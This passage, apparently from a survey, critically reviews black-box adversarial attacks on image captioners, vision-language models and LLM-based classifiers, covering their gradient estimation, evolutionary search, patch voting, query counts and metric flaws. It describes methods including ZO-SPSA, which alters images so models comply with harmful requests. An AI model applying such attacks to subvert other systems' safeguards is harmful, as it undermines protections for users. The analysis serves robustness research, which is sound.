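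With sampled decoding, the expected score is smooth even before the attacker adds noise to the image. Suppose the chance of the truck caption rises in a straight line from 10% at x = 0.7 to 50% at x = 1.1. The expected score then has a true slope of 0.4 at x = 0.9, and the estimator gets this right on average with either of the two smaller steps. But the estimate from a single pair of queries has a standard deviation of about 0.6 at σ = 0.2 and about 13 at σ = 0.01, because dividing by a tiny step magnifies the randomness of the captions. To reduce the error to the size of the slope, the attacker needs about two pairs of queries at σ = 0.2 and about a thousand at σ = 0.01. Sampling therefore gives the limit σ → 0 a useful meaning, but steps close to that limit take too many queries to be practical.

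### The settings in practice

Zhao and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 8 to each query image, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. This noise moves roughly a third of the pixel values by more than 8 levels, the most that any pixel value may change in the finished image. The attack allows this because only the finished image has to look unaltered.

Noise on this scale seems to change captions. Adding noise at a level of 0.025 to a finished adversarial image changed its caption from a bird on a tree branch to a bird on a sunflower. With more noise, the caption again described the painting of sunflowers in the original image. If 0.025 refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, it is about 6 levels out of 255.

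MF-tt takes eight steps, each using 100 noisy queries and one query for the current image, for a total of 808 queries. This is less than a tenth of the median for Ilyas and colleagues' score-based attack, although that attack ran until it succeeded, while MF-tt stops after the eighth step whether or not it has succeeded.

At each step the attacker keeps only the sign of the estimate and moves every pixel value one level up or down. The factor 1/(Nσ) therefore has no effect, and σ determines only how far the noisy images are from the photograph. If none of the 100 noisy images gets a new caption, the estimate is exactly zero and the photograph doesn't change. If one gets a better caption and the other 99 get the old one, the estimate points in the direction of that image's noise. The step then moves the photograph about a tenth of the way towards that image, so in this case MF-tt works like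 a random search with small steps.

Even a perfectly smooth score would give the attacker only a rough direction. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and with 100 random draws the cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is about √(100/150,528), or 0.026, which is an angle of more than 88 degrees. A step in that direction still helps on average, but only a little, and there are only eight steps. It makes sense, then, that Zhao and colleagues start from an image that a transfer attack has already pushed towards the target, rather than from the clean photograph.

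### How much the queries added

They tested the combination on six open vision-language models, which take an image, usually with a question, and answer in text. The photographs came from a standard set of everyday images, and the targets were random captions from another dataset. The scores below are averages over five CLIP text encoders.

| Model | Clean photograph | Transferred image | After queries | Gain from queries |
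|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 | 0.091 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.043 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 | 0.315 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.095 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 | 0.142 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 | 0.092 |

The queries helped in every case, most of all where the transfer had failed. On Img2Prompt, the transferred images scored hardly better than clean ones, and the queries raised the average from 0.476 to 0.791. Scores also rose under each of the five encoders separately, so the attack wasn't just exploiting a quirk of one. However, all five are CLIP models and may well share some weaknesses.

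The table doesn't include a success rate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the attack sometimes fails and show examples, but readers can't work out how often from an average similarity. For example, suppose a caption that conveys the target scores 0.85 and an unrelated one scores 0.417. MiniGPT-4's average of 0.614 could then mean that 45% of the attacks succeeded and the rest had no effect. It could also mean that every caption moved a little closer to the target without conveying it, in which case no attack succeeded.

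The paper's examples show how much an attack's success depends on the criterion used to judge it. For the target "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911", BLIP-2 returned "a pencil drawing of sports car is shown". Most people would accept that as a match unless the make of the car mattered. For a target about a 1990s computer in the style of vaporwave, a retro graphic style, the caption described a cartoon on the side of an old computer but left out the style.

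### Queries on their own

In the table, the queries always start from a transferred image, so the results don't show what queries achieve alone. Zhao and colleagues tested this on UniDiffuser by splitting the budget of 8 levels between the two stages, from all transfer to all queries. They conclude that a suitable mix does best, so queries alone did worse.

UniDiffuser is an odd choice for the test, because it is the model where transfer alone came closest to the final score (0.700 against 0.743) and queries added the least. Img2Prompt would have been far more informative, since the transferred images had almost no visible effect there. Even so, its 0.315 may not be due to queries alone, because a transferred image can be much closer to a caption change than a clean one and still get the same caption. Similarly, the attacker at x = 0.9 is better placed than one at x = 0.2, although both see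 0.45.

When Zeng and colleagues reran the attack as a baseline, the queries improved it very little. On ViT-GPT2, a widely downloaded captioner, adding queries to the transferred images raised the METEOR score by 0.015 with CLIP's image encoder as the surrogate and by 0.019 with the captioner's own encoder. The gains were just as small on Show-Attend-Tell, an older captioner.

This is hard to reconcile with the result on Img2Prompt, where adding queries made the attack work after transfer alone had failed. The two studies used different models, photographs and measures of similarity. Their budgets aren't comparable either, because Zeng and colleagues allowed an average change of 25 levels per pixel, while Zhao and colleagues capped the largest change at 8. Zeng and colleagues also write that they built the version with CLIP's encoder solely to demonstrate that such attacks are ineffective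 in a black-box setting, so they had little reason to tune it. Still, the gain from queries in Zhao and colleagues' table ranges from 0.043 to 0.315 across six models, so a gain near zero on another captioner wouldn't be very surprising.

### Whether the attack is black-box

Zeng and colleagues object to the black-box label because the surrogate was the target's own image encoder. Their objection follows the usage of *I See Dead People* (2023), an earlier attack on captioners, in which a gray-box attacker has the image encoder but doesn't know the complete captioning model. Many vision-language models are built around a public encoder, so an attacker may well have a large part of the target without any leak.

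The results fit this objection fairly well. Zhao and colleagues list BLIP as both a surrogate and a target, and transfer gained the most on it, from 0.450 to 0.755. The gain on Img2Prompt was 0.015.

*Chain of Attack* (2024) also uses the gray-box label, but it objects to the method's queries rather than to the transferred starting image that Zeng and colleagues criticize. It argues that query-based attacks can count as gray-box because the attacker extracts information directly from the target, and it reserves "black-box" for attacks that send no queries. By that standard, Occam and almost every other attack that reads the target's replies would also be gray-box.

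MF-tt uses only the caption returned by the target, so it is string-only, but the starting image may require the target's encoder. The scores in the table reflect both stages together, so citing 0.846 on BLIP as a string-only result considerably overstates what the text feedback achieved.

Later researchers have mostly kept the first half of the method, the transfer step. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024) calls the combined method inefficient because it needs so many queries, and *Chain of Attack* reports matching or beating query-based attacks in some cases with much less computation. In Zeng and colleagues' timings, transfer alone took 29 seconds per image and transfer with queries took 97. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), by a different group, Zhao, Li and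 colleagues, builds on the 2023 paper's image matching and pursues transfer without queries.

### ZO-SPSA, which needs probabilities

One recent attack does return to gradient estimation, and its description makes it sound string-only. ZO-SPSA, which Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) introduce in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, alters an image so that a vision-language model complies with harmful requests. They describe it as a black-box method that works through "input-output interactions" and needs no surrogate. The loss it minimises is

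L(x) = −Σ_i log p(y_i | x, x_t)

where x_t is the text of the request and the y_i are fixed texts of the kind the attacker wants. To compute this, the attacker has to know how probable the model considers each y_i, token by token, whether or not the model would ever write it. A reply in plain text doesn't contain that. Even the probabilities of the words in the reply wouldn't be enough, because the y_i are the attacker's own texts. In the terms used here ZO-SPSA is a score-based attack, a relative of the one in *ZOO*.

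The estimator is close to MF-tt's. It measures the loss at x + hΔ and x − hΔ, where Δ is Gaussian noise, and divides the difference by 2hΔ_i for each pixel value i. The result is very large when Δ_i is near zero, but Guan and colleagues also keep only the sign.

The two attacks differ in step size. Guan and colleagues set the step size h to 0.0001. Their budgets, such as 16/255, imply pixel values between 0 and 1, so the typical change is about a fortieth of one level. Saving the image in an ordinary file, with 256 whole levels per colour, would round that change away. Even without rounding, the two images would almost always get the same reply under greedy decoding, because such a small change shifts the output probabilities but rarely changes the text. Guan and colleagues also warn that when h is tiny, the two losses become too similar to tell apart reliably. In their trial at 0.00001,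 the share of toxic replies moved up and down between 36% and 54%, with no clear trend as the number of iterations grew.

They also list lower GPU memory use as an advantage. Their attack on MiniGPT-4 needs 16 gigabytes, while one that uses true gradients needs 32. That saving matters only to someone running the model on their own hardware.

With a budget of 50,000 forward passes and no limit on how much the image could change, the attack succeeded on 83% of harmful test requests for InstructBLIP, 73% for LLaVA and 60% for MiniGPT-4, according to a manual assessment of the replies. The search used probabilities, and the text of the replies served only to judge success afterwards, so these rates are not evidence of what an attacker could do with the text alone.

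## Image captions: searching by comparing whole outputs

MF-tt weights each random change by how much it raised the similarity score. A simpler attack only needs to rank two captions by closeness to the target, and it keeps the image with the closer caption. Ask, Attend, Attack (AAA), by Zeng and colleagues, uses this comparison to evolve a population of 40 altered copies of a photograph. It uses nothing from the captioner except its captions.

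### How the population moves

AAA uses differential evolution, in which every copy x_j faces a challenger in each generation. The attacker builds a mutant from differences between members of the population:

v_j = x_j + F(x_r1 − x_r2) + F(x_best − x_j)

Here x_r1 and x_r2 are random members, x_best is the member with the best caption so far, and F is 0.7. The challenger u_j takes each pixel value from the mutant with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise from x_j. The attacker then gets a caption for u_j and measures the caption's distance d from the target text y_t. The distance is 1 minus MF-tt's similarity score, with both CLIP embeddings scaled to length 1. The challenger replaces x_j if its caption is at least as close to the target as x_j's (d(G(u_j), y_t) ≤ d(G(x_j), y_t)).

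Only the order of the two distances matters. Squaring every distance, for example, would leave the search exactly as it was.

The rule also keeps the challenger when the two images tie. AAA's images therefore keep changing while the caption stays the same, whereas MF-tt's image would stay where it is. A later change may then lead to a new caption. When an image gets a better caption, AAA keeps that image instead of taking a small step towards it.

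The Attend stage selects where to change the photograph. It finds the category of everyday object closest to the target sentence and uses an ordinary image classifier as a surrogate to identify which pixels matter most for that category. Those pixels are given a wider range of change. With an average budget of 25 levels per pixel value, the most important pixels can start about 70 levels from their original values. The surrogate doesn't have to resemble the captioner, and several very different classifiers gave similar results.

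### Choosing a target within reach

Before any of this, the attacker has to choose a target sentence, and the Ask stage narrows the choice. The attacker names a theme, such as "photograph", and runs a separate evolution that favours captions sharing words with it. WordNet, a database of synonyms, determines which words match. If m words match, P is m divided by the length of the caption, R is m divided by the length of the theme, and ch is the number of unbroken runs of matching words, the score is

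S = (1 − 0.5 (ch/m)³) · 2PR / (P + R)

This is a version of METEOR. Suppose the theme is "photograph" and a nine-word caption contains one synonym for it. P is 1/9 and R is 1, so the second factor is 0.2. The single match forms a single run, so the first factor is 0.5 and the score is 0.1. A caption without a synonym scores 0. With a one-word theme, as Zeng and colleagues recommend, the score depends only on whether the caption mentions the theme and how long the caption is.

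AAA uses this stage to collect words, taking the nouns, adjectives and verbs from the captions of the surviving images in every generation. Because ties survive here too, the formula as written also includes captions unrelated to the theme. A budget of 25 produces a dictionary of about 90 words. The attacker writes the target by hand from these words, for example "a man is looking at a cell phone in a mirror". The Attack stage then starts again from fresh noise, so none of the images found so far carry over.

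The target thus consists of words that the captioner already produces for altered versions of the same photograph. Zeng and colleagues show what happens when it doesn't:

| Source of the words | Target | Caption after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | a bird is flying through air | a bird is flying through the air |
| Two dictionaries | a camera is flying through the air | a man is holding a camera |
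| On the theme, but in neither dictionary | a giraffe is eating grass | a person is cutting a piece of food |

This makes AAA less of a targeted attack than the name suggests. The attacker decides what counts as success only after seeing what the captioner writes for nearby images. That suits someone who wants a false caption about phones, but not someone who needs the dog photograph captioned as a red truck, unless "red" and "truck" happen to be in the dictionary.

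### Better search or easier targets

The results below use an average budget of 25 levels. SPICE scores captions by comparing the objects, attributes and relations mentioned in two texts. The gray-box baseline is transfer with queries, using the captioner's own image encoder.

| Attack | METEOR, ViT-GPT2 | METEOR, Show-Attend-Tell | SPICE, ViT-GPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 0.201 | 0.210 | 0.156 |
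| Best gray-box baseline | 0.433 | 0.401 | 0.350 |
| AAA without Ask | 0.398 | 0.364 | 0.412 |
| AAA without Attend | 0.541 | 0.642 | 0.477 |
| Full AAA | 0.696 | 0.855 | 0.634 |

On ViT-GPT2, full AAA beats the baseline by 0.263 on METEOR. Without Ask, the target consists of random words, and AAA's score drops by 0.298, leaving it slightly behind the baseline. AAA's lead therefore depends on the choice of target.

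AAA's lead is fair only if the baselines also aimed at dictionary sentences, and Zeng and colleagues don't specify the baselines' targets for their main results. If the baselines did aim at dictionary sentences, the right comparison is 0.696 against 0.433, and AAA clearly wins. If they aimed at random words, it is 0.398 against 0.433, which is nearly a draw given standard deviations of about 0.2. The one example that shows both attacks side by side suggests that the baselines used dictionary sentences, because both attacks aim at the sentence about the man and the mirror, but this is only one image.

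The random words may also be an unfairly hard test. A captioner writes fluent descriptions of everyday scenes, so there may be no image for which it would produce a sentence built from random words. On SPICE, AAA without Ask beats the gray-box baseline on both captioners and at both budgets tested. The search may be getting some of the content right while missing the wording.

Comparing search methods gives better evidence that the search matters. In the Attack stage, a genetic algorithm scored 0.327 on METEOR, differential evolution with purely random mutations scored 0.538, and AAA's version scored 0.696. The targets were presumably the same dictionary sentences each time, since only the search method changed. Easy targets are not enough on their own, because the genetic algorithm had them and still did worse than AAA with random words. Easy targets and better search both contribute to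 AAA's lead, but the missing detail about the baselines makes it impossible to say how much each contributes.

Zeng and colleagues offer a third explanation, which they call semantic loss. The transfer baseline, from *I See Dead People*, pushes the photograph towards a picture generated from the target sentence. For the target "a man is watching tv", the generated picture was accurate, but the captioner described it as "a man sitting on a chair next to a fire hydrant". Even a perfect imitation of that picture would have produced the wrong caption. This is a real weakness of the transfer step, but it should matter less once queries begin, because the query step compares captions directly with the target text, as AAA does.

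AAA needs more queries than MF-tt's 808. The Attack stage took 46 generations on average, which at 40 queries each is about 1,860. The Ask stage also sends 40 queries per generation, which Zeng and colleagues leave out. Their timings suggest the omission could be large. One generation takes 1.14 seconds, so 46 should take under a minute, yet they report 151 seconds for one example. If all of that time went to generations of the same length, the attack used about 5,300 queries. But the number of generations varied widely, so that image may have been a hard one.

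### HardPatch: masking regions and taking a vote

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compares whole outputs, but uses the comparisons to estimate a direction. Its attack, HardPatch, targets vision-language models that classify images, caption them and answer questions about them. The attack concentrates its changes in a few small regions of the image.

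HardPatch divides the image into a grid of 49 regions and blacks out each one in turn. It uses CLIP's text encoder to measure how far each new answer is from the original, then starts the attack with the region that caused the largest change. Ranking words this way when attacking a text classifier requires confidence scores, but an answer in full sentences can change by degrees, so HardPatch can rank regions using only the text. The ranking also improves the attack. When Ai and colleagues took the regions in random order instead, similarity to the target on one BLIP-2 task dropped from 0.862 to 0.714.

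The attack replaces the chosen region with random noise δ and then improves the noise. For each update it tries 200 random perturbations Δ_k and gives each one a vote:

φ_k = 1 if the new answer is closer to the target than the current answer is, and 0 otherwise

The attack averages the products φ_kΔ_k, scales the result to length 1 and adds it to δ. After 100 updates, it checks whether the answer's similarity to the target exceeds 0.8. If not, it moves to the next region, using up to four regions, or about 8% of the image. Ai and colleagues set a budget of 16 levels for most experiments, but they don't explain how that budget applies to a region replaced with noise.

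### What the vote discards

HardPatch gives a perturbation that raises the similarity from 0.45 to 0.46 the same weight as one that raises it to 0.85. Like AAA, it uses only the order of the scores. But AAA would keep the image that reached 0.85, while HardPatch averages that image's perturbation with all those that made minor improvements.

HardPatch also ignores the perturbations that failed. HopSkipJump counts those as −1, which is sensible because a change that makes things worse suggests going the other way. Suppose the score changes smoothly and the perturbations are Gaussian in a space of many dimensions. An attacker who uses votes of +1 and −1 then needs about 1.6 times as many perturbations to find an equally accurate direction as one who uses the size of each change. With votes of 1 and 0, the attacker needs about 3.1 times as many. These numbers are only a rough guide because scores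 computed from text change in jumps.

If none of the 200 perturbations improves the answer, every vote is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. Ties count as failures, so this could happen often while the noise is far from changing the answer.

A more serious problem is that the noise Ai and colleagues specify mostly adds brightness. Each value of a perturbation is u · exp(u − 1), with u drawn evenly from −1 to 1. These values range from −0.14 to 1 and average 0.135. If 100 perturbations succeed, their average raises each pixel value by about 0.135, give or take 0.03, and the part that depends on the model's answers is smaller still. Each update would therefore mainly brighten the region, whatever the answers were.

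*Pandora's Box* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same noise without this problem. It counts failures as −1 and, when the votes are mixed, subtracts the average vote from each one, which cancels any change that all the perturbations share. HardPatch drops both steps. Ai and colleagues call their noise "normalized", so their code may centre it on zero, but their published formula doesn't.

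HardPatch's vote is better in one respect, because it compares each answer with the current one. In *Pandora's Box*, a perturbation succeeds only if the similarity passes a fixed threshold of 0.55, so an improvement from 0.45 to 0.54 counts as a failure, whereas HardPatch would count it as a success.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

In most experiments the target was the single word "Unknown". Ai and colleagues tested four open models on three sets of images and three tasks. Average similarity to "Unknown" was 0.80 to 0.88 for attacked images and 0.37 to 0.52 for clean ones.

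The paper defines a targeted attack as successful only if the answer matches the target exactly, which would give a similarity of 1, but the algorithm stops at 0.8. As with MF-tt, the averages don't show how many attacks succeeded. If clean images score 0.45, an average of 0.84 could mean that 71% of attacks produced exact matches and the rest left the score unchanged, or that none produced an exact match. The paper also reports an "attack success" of 0.81 in one comparison without stating which test it used. Reporting results for both an exact match and a threshold, as *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* did, would have shown how many attacks succeeded under each test.

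By definition, an untargeted attack succeeds if the text changes at all, but the algorithm continues until similarity to the original answer is below 0.6. This stricter test is more useful because it excludes most rewordings. Average similarity after the attacks ranged from 0.49 to 0.60. Unrelated captions averaged no more than 0.46 in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so answers near 0.6 may still have a fair amount in common with the originals.

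Both sets of averages are close to the thresholds, as expected from a search that stops when it reaches a threshold. They therefore reflect where Ai and colleagues set the threshold more than how much the attack could achieve. On GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, commercial models from 2023 and 2024, the averages were 0.759 and 0.772, so at least some of those attacks failed to meet even the looser threshold.

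HardPatch and *Pandora's Box* share three models and two sets of images, and all 18 clean scores for them agree to three decimal places. However, *Pandora's Box* reports measuring similarity with Sentence-BERT, while HardPatch reports using CLIP. Two different encoders are very unlikely to agree that closely, so either the later paper reused the earlier paper's scores or one of the two names the wrong encoder.

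The baseline is probably about right anyway. As a control, Ai and colleagues blacked out regions without adding any noise, and the answers' similarity to "Unknown" was between 0.46 and 0.48. These answers also stayed more than 0.9 similar to the originals, which rules out that HardPatch works just by hiding objects.

The paper's comparison with rival attacks is less convincing. HardPatch scored 0.841 on BLIP-2 with everyday photographs and HopSkipJump scored 0.738, but the paper doesn't say what yes-or-no test HopSkipJump used on text. All the attacks supposedly had a budget of 8 levels. But HardPatch's six scores in this comparison match the averages of its main results to three decimals, and the paper gives 16 levels as the budget for most experiments. Unless the main results also used 8, HardPatch had twice the budget of its rivals.

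"Unknown" may also be an easy target, though for a different reason than AAA's dictionary sentences. A model might naturally give this answer when it can't make out a picture, so damaging the picture could push the model towards it. The same goes for "I do not know" and "I cannot answer", which Ai and colleagues also tried. Their best evidence against this explanation is the target "Bomb", which reached 0.78 to 0.85. But the choice of target clearly mattered in *Pandora's Box*, where "Unknown" averaged 0.837 on LLaVA and "I hate people" averaged 0.716.

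### Counting HardPatch's queries

Ai and colleagues present HardPatch as cheap to run, but their query counts don't fit their own settings.

| Basis | Calls to the model |
|---|---|
| Reported in the comparison of access levels | 150 |
| Reported as typical | 100 to 300 |
| Masking all 49 regions, plus one update | 249 |
| Masking, plus 100 updates in one region | 20,049 |
| Masking, plus 100 updates in each of four regions | 80,049 |

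After the masking, 150 queries would leave 101, about half of what one update needs. The upper figure of 300 allows for one complete update. The printed algorithm checks for success only after all 100 updates for a region, so the attack needs at least about 20,000 queries.

Many attacks would need several times that. When Ai and colleagues allowed only one region, average similarity was between 0.63 and 0.68, and with two it rose to between 0.70 and 0.77. Since both ranges are below 0.8, a good share of the attacks must have gone on to a third region, which requires at least 60,000 queries.

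The paper doesn't explain the difference. Ai and colleagues may have counted each update as one query, even though it tests 200 perturbations. One query for the original answer, 49 for the masking and 100 for the updates make exactly 150. A computer can process 200 images as a batch, so this could be a reasonable way to count computing steps, but a provider would still receive 200 images. This explanation also conflicts with the paper's statement that the measurements used a batch size of 1.

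The running times are also inconclusive. A single answer takes about 0.1 seconds, so 20,049 answers one after another would take about 33 minutes, but the paper reports 3 to 10 seconds in one place and 2.4 minutes in another.

If the printed settings are correct, HardPatch uses at least ten times as many queries as AAA's Attack stage, not a tenth as many. That would be in line with *Pandora's Box*, which allowed 70,000 queries, although those were for a single patch that works on many images, while HardPatch starts again for each image.

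### Which attack came first

Zeng and colleagues describe AAA (August 2024) in one place as the first black-box attack on image-to-text models and in another as the first black-box targeted attack on them. The broader claim is wrong, because *AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) had used differential evolution against captioners six months earlier. Its untargeted attack alters a small set of pixels and keeps a change if the new caption has a lower BLEU score, meaning it shares fewer words and phrases with the correct captions. It chooses the pixels using Show-Attend-Tell, which is also one of the two captioners it attacks, so only the test on the other, BLIP, is clearly black-box.

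The narrower claim is more defensible, because MF-tt, the earlier targeted attack, could depend on the captioner's own encoder for its starting image.

Ai and colleagues claim that HardPatch is the first hard-label attack on large vision-language models, but *Pandora's Box* attacked LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 two years earlier. It used an adversarial patch with the target "Unknown" and relied only on the text of the answers. *Pandora's Box* shares two authors with HardPatch and also claims to be the first of its kind. Ai and colleagues cite it, but in a long list of attacks that they describe as mostly white-box. They don't cite AAA, though they could argue that its targets were plain captioners that don't take questions. HardPatch's own contribution is narrower than being first. It uses masking to choose the regions and fits the noise to each image.

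## Open-ended labels and translation: grouping outputs into classes

People often use chat models as classifiers, giving the model a sentence and a list of labels and asking which label fits. The model can still answer with a label that isn't on the list, so the possible outputs aren't fixed, just as they aren't for captions. Wang and colleagues call such answers dynamic outputs. They also use the term for classifiers that return several labels at once, because the number of labels varies from text to text. Their attack, TDOA (Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack), groups the answers into a few broad classes, so that the attacker has a fixed list again and can tell when the class has changed.

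How often models output labels outside the permitted list depends on the model and the task. In *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026), a model trained on the permitted labels did so for only 100 of 39,172 texts, mostly with plausible labels such as "shipping-issue". *CEI* (2026) describes off-list emotion labels as frequent even when the instructions rule them out. Wang and colleagues also work with emotions but don't report how often their target models gave off-list labels.

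### Turning answers into classes

The attacker asks the target model to label 50 texts of the kind they want to attack. They use T5, a public encoder, to embed each text and the model's answer separately, and join the two embeddings end to end. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts the 50 joined embeddings into three groups. It places three centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

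Texts labelled "Joy", "Love" or "Happy" (which is not on the list of labels) should end up in one group and texts labelled "Anger" in another. Every text then has exactly one class, whatever the model wrote. The attacker trains a surrogate to predict this class from the text alone. A change in the surrogate's predicted class can then count as a misclassification again, and the attacker can use its probabilities to measure progress before the class changes.

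The attacker then averages the text embeddings in each group and aims at the group whose average is furthest from the text under attack. To find the words that matter most, they delete each word w from the sentence S in turn and compute

PS(w) = P(furthest class | S without w) − P(furthest class | S)

In Wang and colleagues' example, "Mike hate this awful food", the surrogate gives the furthest class a probability of 6%, and deleting "hate" or "awful" raises that probability the most. The attacker replaces these words first, each time choosing the synonym that raises the probability most, such as "abhor" for "hate". The search stops when the surrogate predicts a different class or the sentence's similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

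Aiming at the furthest class is meant to help with texts near a border between classes, where a tiny change can change the surrogate's class without affecting the target. Without this step, average success on the language models fell from 45.5% to 37.1%. However, the search stops when the surrogate's class changes at all, so it can still stop too early on a text near a border.

### Whether the classes matter

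It is doubtful that the surrogate learns broad classes of meaning, because it gets very little training for a network of 12 layers. With 50 texts, batches of 32 and three passes through the data, training updates its weights only six times.

Wang and colleagues also replaced T5 with other ways of turning text into numbers, including one-hot vectors, and the attack's success rate stayed between 40% and 50%. One-hot vectors give every item its own entry, so "Happy" is no closer to "Joy" than to "Anger". If the attack works equally well with them, it probably doesn't depend on grouping answers by meaning.

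The success rate rose from 38% with two groups to 43% with three and 50% with four, while similarity to the original text fell from 0.976 to 0.947. Wang and colleagues explain that with more groups, the furthest one is further away, so the altered text moves further from its original meaning. Some of the extra successes may therefore come from texts that deserve a different label.

On the other side, success on the language models fell by about 23 percentage points when Claude replaced the clustered surrogate. But the word ranking needs class probabilities, and the paper doesn't explain how they were obtained from Claude. A simpler control would have been to swap in random synonyms until the text reached the same similarity.

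### One query or five

The two main results are success rates of 50.81% for dynamic outputs, with one query per attacked text, and 82.68% for static outputs, with five. Static outputs come from ordinary classifiers with a fixed list of labels. With five queries, the attack counts as successful if any of the five altered texts changes the answer. The table compares the one-query and five-query versions with CE Attack, the strongest competing label-only attack on the language models. Emotion contains Twitter messages, and SST5 contains film reviews with five grades of sentiment.

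| Target and texts | TDOA, one query | TDOA, five queries | CE Attack (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Emotion | 40.8% | 63.7% | 58.0% (17) |
| GPT-4.1, Emotion | 50.3% | 75.2% | 60.3% (15) |
| GPT-4o, SST5 | 32.0% | 56.1% | 55.6% (12) |
| GPT-4.1, SST5 | 50.8% | 80.7% | 66.8% (16) |
| DistilBERT, SST5 (static) | 50.6% | 82.7% | 42.8% (46) |
| RoBERTa, SST5 (static) | 42.5% | 76.8% | 31.6% (58) |

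With the same number of queries, the best dynamic and static results are nearly equal. On the language models, TDOA with one query does worse than CE Attack in every row. With five queries it does better in every row, and its texts also stay closer to the originals. The comparison with HQA-Attack and another attack, Leap, is less reliable, because each attack's success rate, similarity and query count for GPT-4.1 are identical on the two datasets. This is probably a copying error.

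The query counts leave out the 50 queries used to label the first texts, though these add little per text if the attacker goes on to attack a thousand. More importantly, the attack makes its single query after the search, to check whether the altered text works. TDOA is therefore a transfer attack whose surrogate is trained on 50 of the target's answers.

### When "Joy" becomes "Happy"

For language models, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the new answer differs from the old one. Suppose the model labels a cheerful sentence "Joy", then answers "Happy" after one synonym swap. The attack counts as a success because the string changed, although its meaning barely changed. If the answers came in the opposite order, the attack would also count as a success, even though it moved the model from an answer outside the list of allowed labels to one on it.

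TDOA treats both words as positive, so by its own reasoning a change from one to the other shouldn't count as a success. Wang and colleagues use the grouping to guide the attacker's search but not to score the results. They could have required the new answer to belong to a different broad class. *CEI* lists several ways to group emotions, including a lexicon that maps about 27,000 words to basic emotions. *Task-Aware Calibration* (2026) groups free-form answers with an entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another.

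The person running the classifier can also limit the output to the listed words and choose the most probable one, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. This rules out "Happy", but it doesn't help with SST5, where a change from "negative" to "very negative" counts as much as a change to "very positive". GPT-4.1's 50.8% would be more informative if Wang and colleagues had reported which labels changed into which.

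For classifiers that return several labels, they use a separate metric, the label intersection attack success rate:

LI-ASR = 1 − average of |old labels ∩ new labels| / |old labels|

If "Joy, Surprise, Love" becomes "Joy, Anger", one of the three old labels remains, so the LI-ASR is 67%. If the classifier keeps all three and adds "Anger", the score is 0%, because the metric doesn't count new labels. Despite its name, LI-ASR is an average, so like the average caption similarities it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. On three emotion classifiers, TDOA scored between 29% and 53% with one query, while the best competing label-only method reached 28%.

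### How often answers change without an attack

An answer can also change without an attack. To measure how much TDOA adds, we need to know how often the answer changes when the same text is sent again and when it is harmlessly reworded. Wang and colleagues report neither rate.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) sent the same multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature 0. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the same option all ten times for 99.6% of questions, but the full replies were identical for only 37%. On college mathematics the figures were 50% and 0%. A single differing run breaks the match, so two runs would match more often than these percentages. Shorter replies were also more stable, which should favour one-word labels.

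Other repeat tests found smaller differences. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that 1% to 7% of repeated outputs differed as strings, but a language model judged over 99% equivalent in meaning. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) used three language models to sort survey answers into categories. One model gave identical results in two runs, and the other two came close.

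Rewording the instructions changes labels more than repeating a run does. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measures agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.90 to 0.95 between repeated runs, but only about 0.7 after the instructions were reworded with the same meaning. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) made changes such as reordering the answer options, which changed 10.5% to 25.4% of labels for a model with 8 billion parameters and an average of more than 5% for one with 405 billion. Both studies changed only the instructions, whereas TDOA changes the text, so neither gives exactly the right baseline.

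Five attempts make the problem worse. If an answer has an independent 5% chance of changing on each query, it has a 23% chance of changing at least once in five queries.

TDOA's results still can't be mostly noise. Another attack in the comparison, LimeAttack, sent GPT-4o about 26 queries per text on Emotion and succeeded on only 23% of texts. If answers often changed by themselves, that many queries should have produced more successes. So TDOA's 40.8% success rate with one query probably includes a real effect of unknown size.

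Wang and colleagues tested a defence in which GPT-4o paraphrases each attacked text before the target model sees it. GPT-4.1's answer on SST5 still changed in 44.3% of cases. Some of those changes may come from the paraphrasing itself, because they don't report results for GPT-4o's paraphrases of the original texts, which would have measured the effect of harmless rewording.

For a fair comparison, the harmless changes should be as large as the attacker's. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) offers a way to do this with a flip rate for each strength s:

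FR(s) = inputs of strength s whose answer changed / all inputs of strength s

One could plot this curve for harmless rewordings and for attacks, and read the attack's effect from the gap between them.

Language models used as multi-label classifiers need the same control. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), sets of labels from repeated GPT-4o runs at temperature 0.7 agreed with a kappa of only 0.52 to 0.54, so an LI-ASR well above zero would be unsurprising in that setting even without an attack.

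### Measuring damage to a translation

Wang and colleagues also apply TDOA to translation, treating each possible translation as one of infinitely many labels. They measure how much worse the translation becomes, because few translations stay exactly the same when the source changes.

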